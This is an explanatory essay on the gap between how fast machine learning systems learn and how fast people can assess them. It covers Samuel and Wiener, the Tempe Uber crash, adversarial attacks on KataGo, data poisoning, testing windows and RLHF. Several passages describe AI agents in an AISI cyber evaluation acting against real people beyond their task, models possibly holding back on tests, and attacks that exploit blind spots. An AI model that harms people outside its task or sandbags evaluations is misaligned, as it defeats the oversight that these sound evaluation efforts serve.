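# Can machine learning systems be trusted when they learn faster than people can assess them?

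## The argument that machines learn faster than people can check them

In machine learning, a branch of computing, a program gets its behaviour from examples or practice instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. Image recognition, translation software, chatbots and self-driving cars all rely on it. The program adjusts to its examples automatically, and often quickly, but people have to assess what it has learned by testing it, inspecting it and reviewing its record. The assessment lag is the time between a system learning something and people finding it out. People may already be riding in a self-driving car during this lag, and the question is whether they can reasonably trust it.

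### What training changes

Ordinary software, such as a tax program, follows rules that one programmer wrote and another can read and check. For many tasks, though, nobody knows how to write such rules. *Machines Are Learning, Too* (Llorens, 2020) gives the example of naming the objects in a video. No programmer can write steps that repeatedly get from the colour values of hundreds of thousands of pixels to the right label.

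So the developer writes a general formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, and supplies millions of photographs with their correct labels. Training is the automatic adjustment of those numbers. In its commonest form the computer runs the formula on some photographs, measures how far the output lies from the right labels, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

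new parameter = old parameter − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that parameter)

The system repeats this until the error stops falling, and the result is a long list of numbers. Whatever rule the system follows is spread across all of them, so there is no single entry for "four wheels and a windscreen, therefore a car". Nobody wrote the rule, and with millions of parameters (billions in large language models), nobody can simply read it from the numbers.

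A version is a system with one fixed set of parameters. Training it further, even briefly on a few new examples, produces a new version, which may differ from the old one in ways nobody intended.

An early example is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote in the 1950s. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of 16 terms, each measuring a feature of the board, such as mobility. After each move, it compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, it gave more weight to the terms that had counted in the position's favour. When a term kept proving uninformative, the program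 moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

Samuel supplied 38 candidate terms, and the program found their weights and signs. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the top weight, which is a fair indication of how little he could have predicted. Still, he could follow the program's learning because it frequently printed its 12 leading terms, few enough for him to read.

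### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), concluded from the checkers program that such machines escape the fully effective control of the people who make them. He said the program needed 10 to 20 hours of play to beat its programmer, somewhat more than Samuel's own figure.

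Wiener conceded that people can perhaps, in principle, sooner or later understand any machine they build. But he saw no guarantee that they will understand it in less time than the machine takes to do its work, or even within a given number of generations, so their criticism may come too late to matter. He held that, to avoid disaster, people's understanding must develop "pari passu with the performance of the machine", that is, in step with it.

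He added that an operator who can stop a machine also needs to know when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know until too late that he should use it. Wiener's most everyday example is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with stock he can't sell, when he should have stopped production six months earlier.

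That factory learns nothing, and here the essay conflates two kinds of speed. One is speed of operation, where a machine acts before a person can react, like the car in another of Wiener's examples that hits the wall before the driver brakes. The other is speed of learning, where the machine's behaviour changes before anyone has understood it. Engineers can study a fast machine in advance if its behaviour is fixed, but learning changes the behaviour they are studying.

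Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Malfunctions aside, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Wiener had already rejected this saying in his essay, where he described it as a common attitude of the man in the street.

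The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour comes from. He set the goal himself by deciding that having more pieces than the opponent was good, and he noted that if the sign of that one term were reversed, the program would only get better and better at losing. Everything it learned served the goal he had given it. But people can choose what goes into a program without knowing what will result, just as they needed centuries to find theorems that follow from the axioms of geometry. Samuel wrote in his own paper that the right weights were unknown at the outset, which was why he had the machine look for them. His reply is evidence against a machine having a will of its own, but it does not show that people can assess what a machine learns as fast as it learns.

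Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments prepared for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", citing the benefits that computers had brought, chiefly in storing and processing information. Little of that work involved learning, so it hardly tested Wiener's warning.

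Sixty years after Wiener, Ashley Llorens, who then led the Intelligent Systems Center at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, restated the worry for machines that drive and might one day operate on patients. Llorens wrote that machines are beginning to learn faster than people can guide their learning and rigorously assess the results. He cited fatal accidents with self-driving cars as evidence. He asked what "final exams" a system should have to pass before anyone trusts it with such work, and proposed that machines' ability to learn should advance at the same pace as people's ability to teach. That could mean slowing the machines down or speeding the teachers up, but Llorens gave no rate or mechanism for either.

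### The argument in premises

Put together from Wiener and Llorens, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training gives a system behaviour that its developers did not specify and cannot predict in detail.
2. People find out what that behaviour is only by assessment, which takes time.
3. Training produces new behaviour faster than people can assess it.
4. People use the system, or are exposed to it, before they have finished assessing it.
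5. Where mistakes cost lives, trust is reasonable only after adequate assessment.
6. Therefore people are relying on systems that they have no adequate reason to trust.

The conclusion follows even without the third premise, that machines learn faster than people can check them. An unassessed system that took ten years to train would be no more trustworthy on the road than an unassessed system that took an afternoon. Fast learning also does no harm by itself, because people can freeze a system and take as long as they need to assess it, provided they don't use it in the meantime. Samuel's program learned in about 8 hours, but he could have frozen it and studied its 16 weights for 8 years without leaving anyone worse off.

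The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise. Speed matters when it makes that premise hard to avoid, which happens in three situations.

A system may keep learning while people use it, as Samuel's checkers program did. The program had two halves, Alpha and Beta, which played each other. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's when Alpha had proved the better player. Alpha also played human opponents, so any assessment of its play described a version that had changed by the next move. To test Alpha properly, Samuel switched the learning off. The result was sound for the frozen version but grew out of date once learning resumed.

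The same difficulty can arise even when a system does not learn while in use, if its developer releases a new version before anyone has finished assessing the last one.

Training can itself be hazardous, and freezing the finished system cannot prevent damage done during training. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably have wiped out humanity already, so it would have to train on war games. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Simulation takes the danger out of training, but someone must still check the scoring rules before the machine is used in a real war.

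### Too little time, or too little understanding

When understanding fails to keep step with performance, in Wiener's phrase, assessors may lack the time to apply methods that would answer their question, or they may have no method that would work however much time they had. A rough way to tell which is to imagine that training stops for ten years. If the assessors would then finish the job with the tools they already have, the problem was a lack of time.

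Most of Llorens's own examples involve problems that more time for testing would not fix. Suppose a developer photographs vehicles in Chicago to train a recognition system, and all the sedans in the pictures happen to be red. The system learns to treat red as a sign of a sedan. The usual check is a held-out test set, data that the developer keeps out of training and uses to estimate performance on new cases. The held-out sedans come from the same streets and are red too, so the system passes. Running the same test for another year would not reveal the error, because someone has to think of testing sedans of other colors.

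Llorens also describes deliberate tampering. An attacker adds a skull and crossbones to half the sedans in the training pictures and labels those sedans fire hydrants. The trained system then fails to recognize a car with a skull-and-crossbones sticker as a car. An assessor who doesn't know about the sticker could test the system on thousands of ordinary cars without finding anything wrong.

Slower training on the same photographs would still teach the system the same two lessons. Slowing down gives researchers more time to check a system, but it helps them understand it only indirectly at best, if they use the time to invent better methods. This limits both Llorens's remedy and the reassurance offered by the point about frozen systems, since unlimited time to examine a system helps only people who know what to look for. Llorens comes close to conceding this when he imagines an algorithm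 as complex as a human brain, whose workings would be nearly impossible to understand, and asks whether people could ever reliably test or trust it.

### Was fast learning the cause of the Tempe crash?

Llorens does not name the accidents he has in mind. The best documented candidate is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

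The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, alternated between the two, and then classified her for a while as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. By default, it assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane were travelling along that lane. It registered that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but waited one second before braking because Uber's engineers had built in a delay to avoid hard stops for false alarms. By then, the car could not avoid the crash within the braking limits that Uber had set, and the system was designed to respond in that case with a warning sound and a gentle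 slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The car initially had enough time to stop. Under Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could increase, a car at 44 mph needs, by rough calculation, about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any moment in the first three seconds after detection would have let it stop in time.

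Hardly any of this looks like a system learning faster than people could assess it. The pause before braking, the discarded record and the lack of any provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk were design choices that Uber's engineers could have reviewed at any time. Only the repeated changes in how the system classified the woman may well owe something to training, and a design that kept her tracking history would have coped with them better. The car ran the same numbered software version as the rest of Uber's Volvo XC90 test cars, rather than changing from day to day in a way nobody could follow, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

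The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. It also listed where the pedestrian crossed and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests as contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. When Volvo simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movements with that braking active, the car missed her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

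Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which was about six months newer. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said this version would have recognised a pedestrian and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result deserves some caution, because Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew the accident in detail. If the result is right, engineers could find and fix these defects within months once they looked.

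The crash is a good example of the fourth premise but a poor one of the third. People were exposed to the system before anyone had adequately assessed it because the company and the state had not done the work, though they had time. One crash cannot establish what caused others, but it does show that an accident involving a learning machine is not by itself evidence about how fast machines learn.

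### Trusting people without inspecting their brains

A common objection to this argument is that people already trust drivers, pilots and doctors, though they understand how those people's brains work hardly better than they understand a neural network, so there is no reason to require more of a machine.

The objection is right that a record of behaviour can be enough to justify trust without inspection. Wiener himself describes how Nelson estimated the skill of enemy fleets from their record in earlier battles and acted on that estimate with great success.

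A track record supports trust only if whoever earned it is still much the same. A surgeon changes little from one month to the next, but a retrained system may behave differently from the old version in situations nobody has tested, so the old version's record applies only partly to the new one. Examinations for people also rely on long experience of how people fail. A driving examiner can assume that a candidate who recognises red sedans will recognise blue ones, but cannot assume this of a trained system. Human errors are also to some degree independent of one another, whereas every car in a fleet that runs the same version shares the same faults.

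The comparison with people therefore supports trusting a system based on its conduct, if the system stays unchanged long enough to build up a record and its tests suit the particular ways it fails. Developers who replace their systems every few weeks lose much of that basis for trust.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

If a developer releases a new version every 4 weeks and one team needs 6 weeks to assess each, then in 48 weeks the developer releases 12 versions and the team assesses 8. These figures are illustrative, since measured delays vary widely. The number of unassessed versions after t weeks is t × (1/4 − 1/6), which grows by one every 12 weeks as long as both rates hold.

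A count of 8 out of 12 sounds tolerable. The dates are worse. If each version goes into use on the day it appears, and the team takes them in order, the calendar looks like this:

| Version | Goes into use (week) | Gives way to the next (week) | Assessment ends (week) | Lag (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 28 | 32 | 48 | 20 |
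| 12 | 44 | 48 | 72 | 28 |

No version's assessment is finished while that version is in use. If the team always moves on to the newest version and skips the ones in between, the lag stays at 6 or 8 weeks instead of growing, but a third of the versions are never assessed. Hiring a second team clears the backlog, because two teams together can finish an assessment every 3 weeks. But each assessment still takes 6 weeks, so it ends 2 weeks after the version has gone out of use.

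This problem has three possible solutions. Assessors can work faster, though in this example they would have to cut the time from 6 weeks to well under 4 for the result to be of much use. They can assess less, either because they can show that a new version differs from the last only in some limited respect, or because the system can do so little damage that using it unassessed is acceptable. Or the developer can change the system less often, which is what proposals to slow AI development amount to in this case. Releasing a new version every 6 weeks would eliminate the backlog, but assessors would finish assessing each version on the day it was replaced. For people to use an assessed system, the developer must also delay each release until the assessment is finished.

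## How long it takes to find out what a system has learned

That example used invented figures. Real ones are scarce because hardly anyone records when an assessment lag begins and ends. Board games are the best place to look, because developers have published the training times of several game programs and researchers have kept studying those programs for years.

### Learned in hours and checked in hours

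In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Training that version took several months, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and overtook it after 36 hours of training.

DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero passed the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than 2. After 8 hours of training at Go, it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised processors played the practice games at once. A single processor would have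 needed more than two years to play as many chess games as they played in those 4 hours.

Measuring AlphaZero's strength took little work. Silver and colleagues had it play 100 games against each champion program, at one minute a move, and it lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. At that speed, a chess game with 80 moves a side lasts at most 160 minutes, and many games can run at the same time. DeepMind had built a similar check into AlphaGo Zero's training. It used a new version to play the practice games only if that version won more than 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero's training dropped that step and kept updating one network.

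A match shows how well a program plays against the opponents it meets, but little about how it would do against someone who plays in a way nobody has tried.

### A blind spot in a superhuman player

In 2019, David Wu published KataGo, a free Go program trained in much the same way. Professionals and enthusiasts played against it and used it to analyse their games for years, and by 2022 it was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to beat it.

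Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. Unlike a program that gets better at Go in general by playing itself, the adversary learned only from its own moves against KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a set threshold.

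The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then wrote a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got a very different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on expensive home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stayed above 99% for most of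 the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary otherwise plays poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

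Repairing the weakness has proved harder than finding it. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions, and by May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against that version when the version examined 4,096 positions per move.

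*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's own, which had more than doubled KataGo's training on ring positions by December 2023. A ring attack still won 65% of games against that version, and a new attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, won 91% at a lower search setting. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version.

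For the second defence, the researchers alternated attack and repair over nine rounds. The resulting program beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, then won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, but ring attacks beat it too. Human players find all these rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned each variant separately instead of the general idea.

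The original weakness was found roughly three years after KataGo was published. That lag is for the program rather than any one version, and the version that Wang and colleagues attacked dated from 2022. Their best attack also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but poorly on an earlier one, so nobody knows exactly when the weakness arose.

The amount of work required also does little to explain why the weakness took three years to find. Training the ring adversary used about 2,220 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. Professionals had already studied the program for years without finding the weakness, and another three years of ordinary play might not have revealed it either. They lacked a method for finding it. Once Wang and colleagues had one, they beat the repaired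 version of May 2023 in time for a conference that summer.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A system can also learn something valuable that people don't know about. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* looked mostly for ideas people already had, and showed that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network, although it had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for ideas that were new to people.

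When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. For each position along the way, the activity inside its network is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step t:

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

Many lists of weights could satisfy this, so they chose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at or near zero. Each list v chosen this way is a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's preferred plan increases. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

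About one candidate concept in 57 passed both of the researchers' tests. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

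Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. As a group, they did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

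These results are encouraging but limited. Only four players took part, and none studied unrelated puzzles for comparison. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers concede that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with players who already look for them routinely.

The grandmasters learned to find certain moves, but that falls short of explaining what AlphaZero knows. They never saw names for the concepts, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. In one puzzle, AlphaZero makes a bishop move that provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later. An earlier version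 of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also reports that one player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the corresponding one afterwards, in positions where AlphaZero values space and active pieces above winning back a pawn.

The cases so far compare as follows:

| What people found out | Training | Work needed to find it | Approximate lag |
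|---|---|---|---|
| How strong AlphaZero was at chess | 4 hours to pass Stockfish | 100-game match | Hours or days |
| KataGo's weakness for rings | Over 15,000 GPU-days | About 2,220 GPU-days | 3 years from first publication |
| The same weakness after the first repair | 5 months of repair training | About 1,150 GPU-days | 2 months |
| Unfamiliar chess ideas in AlphaZero | Hours | Access to the network, two rounds of screening, four grandmasters | Almost 6 years |

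The lag depends far more on what people want to find out than on how fast the system trains. AlphaZero appears in both the fastest and the slowest rows because people could assess its strength as fast as it learned, but not its ideas. Researchers didn't work on those ideas continuously over the six years, and the delay harmed no one.

### How long testers get before a release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the latest versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They write, program and operate software, so no single test can show how capable or how dangerous they are. Developers seldom publish how long training took, so it is more useful to compare the time testers get with the time between releases.

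In 2023, OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4. By April 2025, it was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times report. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the tests. They said that the shorter testing times affected both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups, and that the tests had become less thorough. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

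The sources were anonymous. A shorter period also need not mean a worse assessment, because testers can reuse tests they built for earlier models, and a new model may differ only modestly from the last. But a cut from six months to a week leaves testers one twenty-sixth of the time, and their tools would have to improve a great deal to compensate.

Releases can be only weeks apart. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The two Claude models belong to different product lines, and one three-week gap does not establish a pace. But if Anthropic continued to release a model every three weeks, an evaluator who spent six months on Mythos 5.1 would finish after eight more releases.

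Outside evaluators may also have to wait for access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model when it was released. ITPro cites a report that the White House asked both companies to withhold their 22 September models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

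In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). That access depends on the companies' goodwill, because AISI has no legal power to make them share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in November in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

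Safety problems in the evaluations themselves can also halt testing. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening controls on internet access, monitoring evaluations as they run, and rethinking their design. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four models in the month before that announcement. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), AISI issued guidance later in October on gaps that appear during the training and evaluation of frontier models.

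### When models outgrow the tests

Even testers with plenty of time need tests that are hard enough. Researchers call a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) saturated when a model solves nearly all of it. The score then no longer shows how much more the model could do.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has run into this with its best-known measure, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t:

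chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's model o3, h was about 110 minutes. An estimate of h is reliable if the model completes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. If it completes most of the long ones too, h lies beyond the range of METR's tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

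In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a human 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, METR (2026) reported that the set was becoming saturated and the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. METR now warns in its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

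Longer tasks would raise that ceiling, but models would soon reach the new one if recent growth continued. METR estimates that time horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a ceiling of 16 hours would have to rise about sevenfold in a year, to some 116 hours, to keep up. A human expert would then take nearly three working weeks to complete each new task at the top of the range, and METR needs such experts to time the tasks.

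Tests also get more expensive to run as the tasks get longer. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A task that takes a working week is about 40 times longer than a one-hour task, but the bill is about 1,000 times larger.

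Evaluators who save money by limiting how many tokens a model can use may conclude that it can't do things it can do. In AISI's study, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

Some of AISI's cyber tests have already become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The longest of these tasks takes a human 12 hours, and without the cap AISI could not calculate a time horizon at all, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI's harder simulations can still measure some improvement. Mythos Preview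 completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by the co-founder of Armadin, a company that tests security with AI agents, that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He has a product to sell, but AISI's results point the same way. Scores from saturated tests still show the least a model can do, though it may be capable of slightly more if it noticed the test and held back. But to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, evaluators need to know the most it can do, which a saturated test cannot show.

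### Where assessment does keep up

Some flaws turn up quickly. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing needed 20.4 GPU-days of training, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, so training it on twenty GPUs could have taken about a day. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release.

Many skills are easy to check even if they are hard to acquire, as AlphaZero's strength at chess was. Checking that a program runs or that a mathematical proof is valid can be much easier than writing it. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can do a given job may have the answer within hours.

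A third reason for optimism is that progress on some measures has been fairly steady. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Evaluators who trust a trend like this can build tests before they need them. If the best model manages 2-hour tasks today and horizons double every 4.2 months, they have about a year to prepare 16-hour tasks.

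But such a plan can fail with little warning. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI does not know whether these results are a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

A trend in one field is also a poor guide to another. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. A forecast of a system's ability does not predict its flaws, either. The Go program KataGo grew steadily stronger for years but remained vulnerable to a trick that a beginner could learn to counter.

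### Flaws that nobody has found

All the lags above are for things that somebody eventually found, because a lag can't be measured until then. Suppose a system has three flaws, and testers find one after a day and another after three days. The average lag is two days, which looks excellent. If someone finds the third flaw after three years, the average jumps to about a year, but until then nobody can tell from the record that a third flaw exists. A short average lag may mean that the testers are good or that they have found only the easy flaws.

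The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because researchers study and publish the surprising cases, while a search that finds nothing is less likely to become a paper. KataGo's weakness, for example, became well known because it was so absurd for such a strong player. These few cases show that the lag ranges from hours to years, sometimes for the same system, but they can't establish how long it usually is.

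The record becomes even less complete when developers replace their systems. Once a developer withdraws a version, few people have a reason to keep examining it, so many flaws that existed only in that version will never have a discovery date. KataGo is an exception because its whole training history is public, and researchers can still test old versions. With most commercial frontier models, outsiders can't do this after the developer switches the old version off.

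## How much human judgement reaches a system during training

People can also assess a system while it is still learning. If their judgements steer the learning, they have less to find out afterwards. A system in training produces far more behaviour than anyone can watch, so people commonly judge a small part of it and leave the rest to a second model.

### From one comparison to a trained model

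In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's preferences to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. The training was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the well-rewarded ones become more likely. A programmer usually writes the rule that sets the reward. Such a rule is hard to write for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better.

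So a person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The choice goes into a database. From this database a reward model, a model trained on human judgements that then scores another model's outputs, learns to give each clip a score r. For clips A and B, the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

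Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The main model then practises against the reward model's scores with nobody watching, while the person compares new clips of its latest behaviour. Each human choice therefore affects the main model only indirectly, by shifting the reward model a little, together with hundreds or thousands of other choices.

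Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 time steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or about 0.55%. The average comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds, and the experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

Seven hundred human comparisons were enough for the simulated robots to do nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, and in Q*bert the program never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons. The researchers estimated that five hours of judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so they saw little to gain from reducing the human judging further.

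The timing of the judgements also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the main model later behaved in ways the reward model had never learned to score. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the main model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

Developers have since trained language models the same way, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

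### What it costs to judge one per cent

Suppose a system goes through 10 million episodes of training (an episode is one game or one conversation), and people judge 1% of them at 30 seconds each:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 30 seconds = 3,000,000 seconds, or about 833 hours

One person working 40 hours a week would need 21 weeks, and 21 people would need one week. Judging every episode would take one person about 40 working years. A large company could afford even that, if it could find enough competent judges.

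A random 1% sample of episodes will reveal common faults but will probably miss very rare ones. In a run of ten million episodes, a fault that occurs once in every thousand will appear about 100 times in the sample. A fault that occurs once in a million will appear only about ten times in the whole run, and the sample has a 90% chance of missing every case.

Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2016) had described a related problem a year earlier in *Handling adversarial errors*. If a learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it makes on average 100 bad decisions for each one that somebody corrects. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes, which counts only the corrected ones, therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. He concluded that people should review the cases most likely to be surprising instead of a random sample.

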